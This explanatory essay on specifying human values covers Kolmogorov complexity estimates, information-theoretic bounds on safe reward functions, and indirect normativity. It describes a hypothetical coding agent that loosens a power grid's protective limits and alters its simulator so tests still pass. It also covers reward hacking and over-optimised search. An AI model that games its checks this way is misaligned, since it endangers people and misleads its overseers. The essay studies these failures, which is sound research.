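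Yudkowsky thinks factual reasoning is different. Humans evolved to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, yet they discovered general relativity. They could do so because a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, work for nearly all factual questions. If values have no similar core of principles, a system that handles three moral problems well may fail on a fourth that is unlike them. Yudkowsky therefore advises suspicion of a system that produces correct moral answers without a clear source, since it may only have learned what makes its programmers trust it. Language models answer many moral questions sensibly, but they learned to do so from an enormous amount of text in which people discuss what matters to them.

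Yudkowsky also relies on the counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no short description, so anyone who tries to reduce human values to one principle, as Jeremy Bentham did with pleasure, should expect to fail. The article puts the share of such strings that can be compressed to 990 bytes at fewer than 1 in 1,024. The true share is far smaller, below 1 in 10²³, because ten bytes are 80 bits.

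But the count applies to strings picked at random, and human values did not arise that way. The first million digits of π look random, yet a short program prints them. A defender of the thesis can reply that evolution left accidental detail in every part of the brain, so a simple summary of what people want would be a surprising coincidence. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but it doesn't show how much of the detail matters. For example, how easily someone becomes addicted to gambling depends on their brain, but few people would include it among their values.

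### Which object the first premise describes

People disagree with one another, change their minds and act against the values they profess. Inferring what they want from their behavior requires some assumption about the mistakes they make. "Human values" could mean one person's present preferences, everyone's preferences, or what people would endorse after long reflection, and how complex a description has to be depends on which is meant.

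A collection can be simpler to describe than its members. A short program can print every million-bit string in order, but printing just one of them usually takes a program about a million bits long. Similarly, the concerns that all people share might take less space to describe than any one person's preferences, while a separate record for each person would take far more.

Reflection might also simplify values. Someone who hates boredom today could decide that the dislike is only a habit, and someone convinced that pleasure alone matters could stop valuing everything else. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can firmly establish the thesis without first settling what makes something valuable, for instance whether it is valuable because people would endorse it on reflection.

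Even a single principle can leave a lot of detail unspecified. A utilitarian who wants to maximize pleasure has to say which physical processes count as pleasure, whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether the total or the average matters, and how to compare infinite worlds. Reflection would not necessarily lead people to the same values either, because someone who wants a simple morality will probably discard more of their original values than someone who wants to protect what they already love.

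The argument can hold even if "human values" does not refer to a single thing. If every reasonable interpretation of the term is highly complex, a short specification will miss all of them. However, this makes the first premise a stronger claim, because it must be true of even the simplest reasonable interpretation.

### Estimates of size

Dearnaley, in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, roughly estimates this complexity at 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes. The lower figure is based on what zookeepers and parents know. Zookeepers keep most animals alive without simulating their biology, and Dearnaley guesses that twenty books of a thousand pages each, on zookeeping and veterinary medicine, would teach a capable AI system to do the same for one species. Good parents seem to know a similar amount. The upper figure represents a library of 10,000 illustrated books, with a hundred on each of a hundred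 subjects such as medicine, ergonomics and sociology.

Dearnaley's figures estimate how much a system would need to know about people at the start to keep them alive and go on learning what they want, which is not quite the complexity of human values. The system would also have a language model that could predict people's reactions. Dearnaley does not count the information in that model, so the estimate is closer to a complexity conditional on it. Much of the imagined library also consists of facts about bodies and societies rather than values. Dearnaley suspects that a complete model of human values in a usable form would be "truly vast".

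The human genome seems to provide a firmer upper limit. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, which take two bits:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits

The human genome holds about 775 million bytes, which Dearnaley treats as a rough upper limit on the information needed to specify human values. Dearnaley reasons that someone with unlimited computing power could simulate people from their DNA and study the simulated societies until their values became clear. The simulation would also need some data about crops, biochemistry and the Earth. Dearnaley thinks the limit might be ten or even a hundred times too high, because most DNA outside the genes probably has little influence on values.

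DNA alone does not determine what a person values, however. A child grows from a cell that already contains working machinery, and then learns a language and a way of life from other people. Two children with nearly identical DNA can grow up in different religions. If a child hears 10 million words a year for 20 years, then at six characters a word and one bit per character, speech alone supplies up to 1.2 billion bits. A simulation that started from DNA would produce some human society, but probably not one with the history that actually happened. The limit for people as they are is therefore

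K(values) ≤ K(genome) + K(environment and history) + K(values | genome, environment and history) + overhead

Dearnaley explicitly leaves history and social context out of the genome limit, and nobody has a good estimate of how much they add.

Description complexity also ignores running time. Yudkowsky imagines a very short program that reruns evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species to find one that resembles humanity. He rules this out because of the computing power it would take and the harm to the simulated beings. The shortest program that finishes in a reasonable time can't be shorter than the shortest program overall, and may be longer. A specification that a real system could use might therefore need many more bits than the genome contains.

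Trained language models suggest a more practical limit on the complexity of human values. A model with 8 billion parameters of 8 bits each occupies 64 billion bits, and whatever it gets right about human values fits in that space, along with what it knows about subjects like chemistry and cooking. A single direction in a model's internal activity can track how good or bad something is. This doesn't show that values are simple, as some people infer, because most of the information is in the parts of the model that compute the activity along that direction.

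### Complex values and simple futures

Complex values don't necessarily lead to a complex future. Suppose someone cares about ten things. Nine of them, such as good food and company, are worth at most 10 points each, and modest resources are enough to earn all 90 points. The tenth is worth a thousandth of a point per unit of resources, without limit. It contributes 1 point out of 91 with 1,000 units, but 1,000 points out of 1,090 with a million units.

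The person's values have not changed, and describing them takes as many bits as before. But an agent that pursued only the tenth value would now achieve about 92 percent of what is possible. If that value were simple, such as having as much of one pleasant experience as possible, the specification and the resulting future could also be simple. Designers of a system that controlled vast resources might then be able to leave out most human values.

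This shortcut works only if each value contributes to the total independently of the others. If the pleasant experience is worth nothing without company, designers have to specify company as well. The shortcut is also useless for an assistant that runs a household, where the nine ordinary values account for nearly all the value. Nobody knows which human values, if any, keep growing in importance as resources increase.

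Simple goals can also have complicated results. The goal of chess can be stated in one sentence, yet people pursuing it have played an enormous variety of games. The complexity of a good future is therefore poor evidence that the specification needed to bring it about must be long.

### Whether an approximation would be enough

Yudkowsky's thesis is false if designers can reliably find a simple goal that achieves enough of the possible value, and he mentions 90 percent, or even 20 percent, as adequate. The argument therefore depends on the length of the shortest acceptable specification, which may be much shorter than an exact one.

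How much shorter depends on how importance is distributed. Let values consist of a million independent yes-or-no questions, and let a specification get a share p of them wrong. Information theory gives the minimum number of bits per question as

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, H(p) is about 0.08, so the specification still needs about 920,000 bits. Tolerating a few errors saves little if every question matters equally. But if the first 10,000 questions account for nearly all of what matters, 10,000 bits are enough.

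Dearnaley expects some parts of the knowledge about how to treat people to matter much more than others. A phone number is different, because dialing 90 percent of it correctly does not reach someone 90 percent similar to the intended person, a comparison Dearnaley credits to Yudkowsky. A doctor who has memorized 99.99 percent of a medical textbook but believes that strychnine cures colds is dangerous, though most of the textbook covers less vital matters. Similarly, many parts of an aircraft, such as the seats and the entertainment system, can fail without causing a crash.

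Dearnaley also imagines people discovering a planet whose intelligent species has died out and trying to raise a new generation from its biology, books and videos. They would understand the species imperfectly, and their first attempt might go badly. Dearnaley still gives them better than even odds of soon doing better than abusive parents of that species would have, partly because the children could tell them what was wrong.

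The guardians in this story want to do well and accept correction. Dearnaley assumes the same of the AI system, which has to be cautious, keep improving its model of human values and avoid drastic changes to society in the meantime. Yudkowsky's thesis concerns a system whose goals are complete when its designers finish, so both could be right. Dearnaley concedes that small errors matter much more when an intelligent opponent is looking for them, and a strong optimizer finds errors in its objective in much the same way.

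In the discussion on Arbital, one reader doubts that how complex human values are affects what anyone should do, because even if everyone wanted only diamonds, people would not be confident enough to commit irrevocably to a definition of what they wanted. Someone replies that the degree of complexity matters for limited tasks. If simple rules could separate good outcomes from catastrophic ones, designers could build a system that painted cars pink without first deciding what the long-term future should look like. They might penalize every effect outside the workshop except the delivery of painted cars. This rule is much shorter than a description of human values, but designers would still have to define "effect", since even the sound of the machinery reaches outside the workshop.

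### How long real specifications are

Two published documents make it possible to check the third premise, that practical specifications are too short. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, a detailed account of the values and behavior that the company wants from its Claude models and uses in training them. The constitution has about 150,000 characters. Willison (2026), in a piece also titled *Claude's new constitution*, gives its length as more than 35,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), which is consistent at about four characters per token.

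OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The version announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) has 63 pages, or about 190,000 characters at 3,000 per page. The company has since revised it, most recently in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Even a version ten times as long would be much smaller than the estimates for human values.

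English text carries roughly one bit of information per character. In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the figure at between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits, based on how well people could guess the next letter of a passage.

A formal specification would probably be much longer than either document. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, define one as a program that examines any other program and returns whether it meets the requirements. They report a conjecture that many tasks have no formal description shorter than a million lines of code, and they describe content recommendation, email drafting and translation as extremely hard to specify. They note that the European Union's AI Act takes 144 pages and is still far from formal. At 40 characters a line and one bit per character, a million lines would hold 40 million bits.

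| Text or estimate | Approximate bits |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic's constitution | 150,000 |
| Model Spec, February 2025 | 190,000 |
| A million lines of code | 40 million |
| Dearnaley's lower estimate | 800 million |
| Human genome | 6.2 billion |
| Dearnaley's upper estimate | 8 trillion |

The conjecture will probably never be proved. If it refers to the shortest possible program, Chaitin's limit prevents a proof for any particular task, since the limit for the usual axioms of mathematics is well below 40 million bits. The conjecture is also not specific to values, because translation requires a great deal of information about grammar and vocabulary. El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat disagreement as a separate obstacle. People might be unable to agree on a specification for content moderation even if they could write one of any length.

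Anthropic's constitution is about 5,000 times shorter than Dearnaley's lower estimate and 40,000 times shorter than the genome. Judged by length alone, the third premise looks obviously true.

### What the reader already knows

The comparison is misleading because it assumes the document must contain everything. The people in Shannon's experiment knew English and a lot about the world, so one bit per character measures only what a text adds to what such readers already know. A customer who asks a bookseller for *Hamlet* needs only six letters to identify a play of more than 100,000 characters. The same six letters would convey almost nothing about the play's contents to someone who had no access to it.

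The second premise therefore needs the conditional form of description complexity. If a reader can work out an object v from a text, then

K(v | what the reader knows) ≤ length of the text + overhead

A description of a few hundred bits can specify an object with a complexity of 10 billion bits if the reader already has most of the information, so the length of the text does not put an upper bound on K(v).

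Both companies depend on such a reader. Askell and Carlsmith use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, which it learned from human text. They prefer cultivating judgment to listing rules, and in most cases they want Claude to understand a situation well enough to construct the rules itself. In presenting the latest Model Spec, OpenAI likewise writes that models need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions do not address. Even a small language model holds 64 billion bits, ten times as many as the genome. That capacity does not show that the model has learned what people value, but it removes the reason to think the document must be too short.

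Yudkowsky's thesis still holds in one form. A system that acts well without further human input may need a large amount of data about human values, and language models do contain a large amount of data. But it does not follow that people would have to write all of it into the specification. The fourth step follows only if what a model still lacks after training exceeds what designers can write, and comparing the raw sizes of values and documents cannot settle this. A comment on Dearnaley's article makes a similar point, that the complexity of human values relative to a snapshot of the internet is much lower and much more relevant.

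A specification must still be long enough to supply the information its reader lacks. If that information amounts to 200,000 bits, a text of 150,000 bits cannot supply it. But length does not make a specification correct. A long document can cover unimportant matters in detail and omit a vital one, and a system can understand a document perfectly without acting on it. A better specification can also be as short as a worse one. In CoastRunners, a reward of one point for finishing the race would have been no longer than the reward for hitting targets.

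## How many bits a safe reward function needs

A specification can be adequate even if it is much shorter than a full description of human values. A more useful quantity is how much information about people's values a reward function must contain for a capable agent to optimize it safely. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on this. Unlike description complexity, which concerns one fixed object, their measure treats the true reward as uncertain. The agent starts with many possibilities for what its designer wants, and the proxy reward narrows them down.

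### Measuring information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose a robot has to open one of eight drawers. Only one is safe, and each is equally likely to be it, so the entropy is 3 bits. A note that identifies the safe drawer carries 3 bits. A note that gives only whether that drawer is in the top four carries 1 bit, or about 0.53 bits if the note is wrong 10 percent of the time.

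For an event that has probability p under one distribution and q under another, the KL divergence is

d(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence d(p‖q) is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. A robot that picks a drawer at random is right one time in eight. To beat chance and be right with probability p, it needs a note carrying at least d(p‖1/8) bits, which is 3 bits for certainty and about 0.6 bits for being right half the time.

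Now suppose there are 1,000 rooms, each with eight drawers, and the designer must write the note before anyone knows which room the robot will enter. To succeed half the time in every room, the robot needs 0.6 bits per room, or about 600 bits in total, although it will use the information about only one room. Marklund and colleagues' theorem works in much the same way.

### The designer, the agent and the environment

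In Marklund and colleagues' model, an outcome is everything the agent goes on to observe. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, this might be the whole future sequence of requests, incoming data and test logs. The true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. They call such rewards consequentialist because they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent produced it. Their result does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating what people do.

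The designer sends the agent a message about the true reward. The message could be computer code or a set of human choices between outcomes. The agent builds a proxy reward from the message, learns exactly how the environment responds to every policy, and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

If r* is the true reward and r̂ is the proxy, a message of k bits satisfies

k ≥ I(r*; r̂)

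A lower limit on the mutual information is therefore also a lower limit on the length of the message. Letting the length vary with the content hardly lowers this limit. If the mutual information is 9 billion bits, the average message can be at most about 35 bits shorter than that.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the highest expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The primordial value, V̄, is the highest expected true reward from a capable agent that optimizes a reward function chosen without that information.

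They illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. If a superintelligent robot instead maximizes the output of an untrained network that scores camera images, it might rearrange the world to produce whatever images score highest. The first robot isn't competent enough to do much damage, so V₀ can be far above V̄.

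The safety threshold, V†, lies between the two baselines:

V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes the best uninformed reward function. Performance is catastrophic if the expected true reward is below V†. If V† is 0.5, performance is catastrophic for an agent that produces a perfect outcome 45 percent of the time and a worthless one otherwise, and also for an agent that always earns 0.45. This definition therefore includes some results that people would ordinarily call disappointing.

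Marklund and colleagues give a much more serious practical example, in which a coding agent manages the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, whereas an agent that did nothing would have left the grid as safe as before. The designers could forbid both changes once they had seen them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that too many failures are possible to list them all in advance.

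### The theorem and why it holds

Some outcomes are easier to bring about than others. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could produce it, then average over the environments that the agent might face. Let p_att be the largest such average for any outcome. Marklund and colleagues prove that if optimizing the proxy achieves an expected true reward of at least V†, then

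I(r*; r̂) ≥ d(V†‖V̄ + σ̄/2) / p_att

The numerator, or KL factor, measures how much better the proxy must do than an uninformed objective. Dividing it by p_att multiplies it by roughly the number of contingencies the designer must cover. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that knowing what the agent can bring about gives no information about which outcomes are good.

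In a simple case, every outcome has a true reward of either 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe), and each policy leads to one definite outcome. If each outcome is attainable with probability p_att, the proof has four steps:

1. Sort the outcomes at random into L = 1/p_att groups. Exactly one group, also chosen at random, turns out to be attainable.
2. In each group, find the outcome with the highest proxy reward. The agent will choose that outcome if the group is attainable. The designer fixed the proxy without knowing which group that would be, so the proxy has to settle all L choices in advance.
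3. A choice made without information is safe with probability V̄. Making it safe with a higher probability v requires at least d(v‖V̄) bits about the rewards in that group.
4. The rewards in different groups are independent, so the bits add up. For a given average success rate V, the total is smallest when every group has the same success rate, so it is at least L × d(V‖V̄).

The groups correspond to the rooms in the earlier example, and the outcomes to the drawers.

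An uninformed policy can do well in this model even when most outcomes are unsafe, because the environment can make many policies lead to the few safe outcomes. Similarly, many ways of moving a robot's joints at random end with it on the floor.

### Working out the numbers

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and the baseline V̄ + σ̄/2 is one in a million. The KL factor is then

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.000001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.999999) ≈ 9 bits

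If no outcome is attainable with an average probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. Other values give the following limits for the same threshold:

| Baseline | Highest attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
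| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 2.4 gigabytes |

The limit changes little with the baseline, which enters through a logarithm, but it changes a lot with attainability. Making every outcome a thousand times harder to attain multiplies the limit by a thousand.

The baseline also differs from the share of good outcomes. If one outcome in a million has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, V̄ is one in a million, but half the standard deviation is about 0.0005, which lowers the KL factor to 4.5 bits. A tighter version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, uses the average reward with negative values counted as zero. That average is one in a million here, so the KL factor is 9 bits again.

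### Whether a gigabyte is too much

Nobody could write 9 billion bits by hand. That is about 60,000 times the information in Anthropic's constitution, at roughly one bit per character. Collecting the bits from human choices between two outcomes would take at least 9 billion choices, because each choice supplies at most 1 bit. At ten seconds per choice, 9 billion choices would take about 12,500 years of full-time work.

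But 9 billion bits isn't a large amount of data for a computer. It is less than twice the size of the human genome and about a seventh of the capacity of a language model with 8 billion parameters. It would fit in 18,000 books of 500,000 characters each, at one bit per character. If developers build a reward model from a language model, whatever the language model learned about people from its training text counts toward the total, even if that text was written for other purposes. The information would have to concern the right questions, though, and the theorem does not show that 9 billion bits would be enough.

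Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. At one terabyte each, a million outcomes would take 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, which would be prohibitive and is nearly a billion times as much as in the example above.

Their illustration uses the space needed to write out a complete outcome, but the KL factor depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a million is safe, the designer and the agent can share a numbered list of outcomes in random order, and the designer can send the number of the first safe one. This typically takes about 20 bits, however long each outcome is to write out. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. That might be true of completely random logs, but an agent that already had a model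 of ordinary logs would have far fewer possibilities to consider.

### Rewards that have nothing in common

The number of bits required depends mostly on the assumption that rewards are independent. Under this assumption, learning how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is, so the proxy has to be a table with a separate entry for each outcome it covers.

Suppose the coding agent's log also records 1,000 coin tosses that nobody cares about and the agent cannot influence. The agent then cannot produce any particular complete log with a probability above 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the theorem's lower limit rises to about 10³⁰² bits. The limit rises even though the designer's wishes are no more complicated, because the theorem treats two logs that differ in a single toss as unrelated and requires a separate reward for each.

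The assumption also helps explain why Marklund and colleagues conclude that "virtually any" consequentialist objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, while Cross and colleagues expect most natural proxies to be well aligned under a demanding test. When outcomes have nothing in common, a proxy that is right about the tested outcomes is no more likely to be right about the rest.

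### Generalizing within groups

Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalization. In this theorem, the agent knows in advance how to divide the outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, but rewards in different groups are still independent. The lower limit has the same form, but p_att is now the highest average probability of attaining any outcome in a given group.

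Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes probably would not lower the limit much, even though larger groups can be easier to attain. They consider environments in which each policy leads to one definite outcome, and suppose that similar outcomes are attainable under the same conditions. A group is then no easier to attain than any one of its outcomes, so the contingency plan would still need millions or billions of entries.

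The coin tosses are a counterexample. Two logs that differ in one toss are nearly identical, but only one of them can happen in a given environment. A group containing both is therefore more likely to be attainable than either log alone. Now suppose a group contains a billion outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a billion. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63 percent. If no group has a higher chance, the limit falls from 9 billion bits to about 14.

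Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Some obstacles, such as a failed power station, rule out many similar outcomes at once, while others affect only details.

The second theorem also excludes generalization from one group to another. Suppose the true reward for running the grid is a weighted sum of 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a hospital lost power. These facts define about a billion groups. But if the agent knows that the reward is a weighted sum, 30 weights of 20 bits each, or 600 bits in total, specify the reward for every group. People do judge new situations by features they share with familiar ones, although human values are not a simple sum and a strong optimizer might exploit small errors in the weights. Marklund and colleagues leave these forms of generalization to future work, and the amount of information a designer needs depends heavily on them.

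### Learning from the environment and asking later

The theorem's other independence assumption rules out learning what people want from the world they have built. For example, engineers put protective shutdowns in a power grid to prevent dangerous overloads. An agent that discovered these devices could infer some of what the engineers care about without any message from them, but it could still miss concerns that left no trace in the equipment.

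Dropping the requirement to fix the proxy in advance reduces the number of bits even more. In the drawer example, a designer who waits until the robot enters a room supplies 0.6 bits instead of 600. In the example with a billion contingencies, the designer could wait until the agent knew what was attainable, then supply about 9 bits instead of 9 billion. Guaranteeing a safe choice would take about 20 bits. Marklund and colleagues accept that fixing the proxy in advance is not the best approach. They suggest that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and designers could correct it as they watch it act.

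A safe outcome can be hard to find even if it takes few bits to specify. If one attainable outcome in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough to specify one, but a person inspecting outcomes in random order will look at about a million before finding a safe one. The agent could do the search, but it would need some idea of what to look for. The person also has to recognize a safe outcome from a description, which the agent may have written.

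The theorem also requires an agent that knows its environment completely and optimizes the proxy perfectly. Marklund and colleagues show with their Goldilocks' Law that even a proxy with very little information can be useful under less optimization pressure. Today's language models usually run with fixed parameters after training and do not explicitly maximize a reward while people use them. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe, since some researchers worry that the models might act as if they were pursuing an objective.

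### Whether every specification of harm is incomplete

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues for a limit that does not depend on how capable the agent is. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let S be a specification. Young's theorem is that

I(O; S) < H(O)

A specification would then always carry less information than the concept of harm, however much data or computing power went into it. The proof's first premise is that harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. The second is that a perfect specification would completely determine what is classified as harmful, which contradicts the first.

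In a later summary, Young derives the strict inequality from the externality of harm and the data processing inequality. The data processing inequality means that processing data cannot add information about its source, so a specification carries at most as much information as the concept. This allows the two amounts to be equal. Young's proposal for testing the theorem also uses "at most" (≤).

External facts can be fully specified. Suppose a town bans three of eight chemicals, and a robot has no idea which. There are 56 possible lists, so the entropy is 5.8 bits. The town's decision is external to the robot, but a copy of the list gives the robot all 5.8 bits. The strict inequality therefore comes from assuming what the theorem was supposed to prove, that something external always contains information the specification lacks.

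A finite document falls short if harm involves more bits than the document can hold, but Young does not estimate how many bits harm in general involves.

Young's better point is that "harm" is ambiguous. People may mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage, and weigh them differently. Young calls the entropy of these meanings semantic entropy and argues that no formal system can guarantee alignment when it is above zero. But positive entropy means only that there is something to learn, and it falls to zero if the designer says which meaning applies.

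People may disagree about which meaning should apply. Young gives the example of a medical system that must treat either one patient with severe injuries or five with moderate ones, and proposes measuring the gap by using people's disagreement about 1,000 such cases as the entropy. In a hypothetical result, the entropy is 0.8 bits and the system's predictions capture 0.4 bits, leaving a gap of 0.4 bits. An entropy of 0.8 bits corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24 percent. A specification could record that split exactly and still be unable to predict what the next person would say. The measured gap would then reflect variation among people rather than something missing from the specification.

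Young also proposes the ratio I(O; S) / H(O) as a measure of safety. This ratio weights every bit equally, so a system could score 99 percent and still lack the one fact that would prevent a disaster. Marklund and colleagues' approach is more informative here because it relates the number of bits to the value of what the agent does.

Because Young expects specifications to remain incomplete, the later summary recommends physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach. Like a circuit breaker, these limits would work whatever the software did. Designers would still have to decide which limits to set, but a limit on force can prevent some injuries without anyone having to define harm.

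### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach agreement. In this model, N agents, some human and some artificial, start with different beliefs and exchange messages to agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ.

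Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, any method of communication needs on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

This holds even if every agent is perfectly rational, has unlimited computing power and receives every message without errors. It is roughly log(1/ε) bits for each objective and each pair of agents.

The number of bits can be small. For 100 objectives, 10 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The total becomes enormous only if the number of objectives does, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable therefore depends on values dividing into a vast number of objectives that people must settle separately, which the bound does not show.

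A stronger bound applies to a narrower class of methods, in which each bit can change beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first establish shared starting beliefs in a particular way. It is on the order of

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits

D is the number of possible states in the smallest task, and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. If 50 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about 10¹⁵. With 100 objectives, 10 agents and ν = 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹⁸ bits.

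Agents with limited computing power can do even worse if they learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. When they disagree about a very rare state, the number of samples they need can grow exponentially with D. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, because finite samples will miss some rare states where the loss is high. Random tests can miss the spike in Cross and colleagues' example for the same reason. But an agent will not necessarily find and exploit a bad state that testing missed.

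Agreement is also different from safety, since the agents might all agree on the wrong score for a dangerous action. Nayebi's definition requires every pair of agents to agree, including every pair of people, but an AI system could serve people who never agree with one another.

Nayebi advises reducing the number of objectives, prioritizing those that people can agree on, and concentrating testing on situations where mistakes would do the most damage. Other objectives could be added later or left to someone else to decide. This would reduce communication, but under the conditions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, an agent that optimizes a short list of objectives will drive the omitted attributes to their lowest levels. A short list is therefore safer as a set of limits on what the agent may do than as all it tries to maximize. Nayebi suggests corrigibility, a system's willingness to let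 people correct it or shut it down, as a goal that needs only a small set of values.

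## Short specifications that refer to human values instead of describing them

A specification could be short even if human values are very complex, because it could refer to what people care about instead of describing it. The system would then work out the details from people or from data about them. Similarly, a will can leave a house to "my oldest living grandchild" without naming anyone. The executor finds out who that is from the family's records, and the author of the will may never have met that person.

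Some defenders of the complexity argument accepted this in principle. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes an Arbital page that says a rule for inferring human values from all the available evidence is plausibly much simpler than a written description of those values. The page adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a rule.

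The will works only if the records are accurate, the family agrees on who counts as a grandchild, and the executor is honest. Similarly, a system whose specification refers to human values needs good evidence about people and a sound way to interpret it, and it has to act on what it finds.

### Values as the result of reflection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for specifying a way of determining values instead of the values themselves. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version, in which the utility of a possible world w is

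U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this idea precise. The proposal in Christiano (2012), *A formalization of indirect normativity*, has three steps:

1. Define a particular person mathematically, as an emulation that behaves as the person would.
2. Place the emulation in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources.
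3. Adopt whatever values the emulation eventually settles on as the AI system's goal.

The definition fixes an answer, and the AI system acts on its best estimate of it, so nobody would have to run the emulation. Incomplete contracts sometimes work the same way, for instance by setting the price at the market price on the day of delivery.

Christiano claimed only that this goal is "not terrible", meaning that a system pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

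*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* argues that an unconstrained search through all possible futures would find some that are extremely bad but meet every criterion people use to judge them. People who inspected such a future would mistake it for a good one. If only one future in a billion were bad but looked better than every good one, a search through a trillion futures would still find about 1,000 of these, and a system that maximized apparent quality would choose one of them.

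The objection is strongest if the reflecting person rates finished futures one at a time. A person who worked out general principles would not have to judge futures selected for their appeal, although the principles could still contain errors that an optimizer could exploit.

A commenter in *An argument against indirect normativity* also doubts that Christiano's approach is on the right track. The commenter agrees that a distant agent could use blackmail to take control of such a system, but points out that the same weakness affects many AI designs unrelated to indirect normativity.

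### The shortest description of a person

The proposal's first step, defining a person mathematically, is harder than it looks. One natural definition is the shortest program that reproduces a record of the person's behavior. Christiano described several problems with such definitions in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), four months before publishing the proposal.

If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest program might simulate the entire universe and then point to the person. Pointing takes very few bits. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic meters and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so picking out one cubic meter during one second takes

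log₂(4 × 10⁸⁰ × 4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 326 bits

A direct description of a brain with 100 trillion connections, at one bit each, would take 100 trillion bits. A program that simulates the universe would be much shorter if the laws of physics and the starting conditions could be written in, say, a million bits.

That program would reproduce the record perfectly, but it would contain no separate model of the person. Indirect normativity depends on what the person would decide in an environment that never existed, and a program that only replays the history of the universe does not compute that decision.

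Another hazard is that the shortest program might describe a world in which an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person. That agent could reproduce the recorded behavior and then change what comes next. It would have a reason to do so if it worked out that someone was using the person's behavior to set an AI system's goals. No one could detect the interference from the record, because a program can match all the recorded behavior and still be wrong about what the person would do afterward.

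A measure of complexity that also counted running time would penalize programs that simulate whole universes. Christiano thought that changing the measure might solve some of these problems, but he did not see a general solution.

The hazards apply when a system follows a formal definition exactly. Language models can also match people's recorded behavior and still be wrong about what those people would want in a new situation, even though they do not search for the shortest possible program and are too small to simulate a universe.

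### Treating a written reward as evidence

A more modest approach starts from an ordinary reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the system treats the designer's reward as a proxy for what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. The system infers the true reward from this proxy, the environment for which the designer wrote it, and a set of possible true rewards.

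The inference depends on an assumption about designers, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states plainly. Designers are likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behavior with high true value in the training environment. One way to write this is

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true return of the proxy's policy in training)

The number β measures how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a distribution over true rewards.

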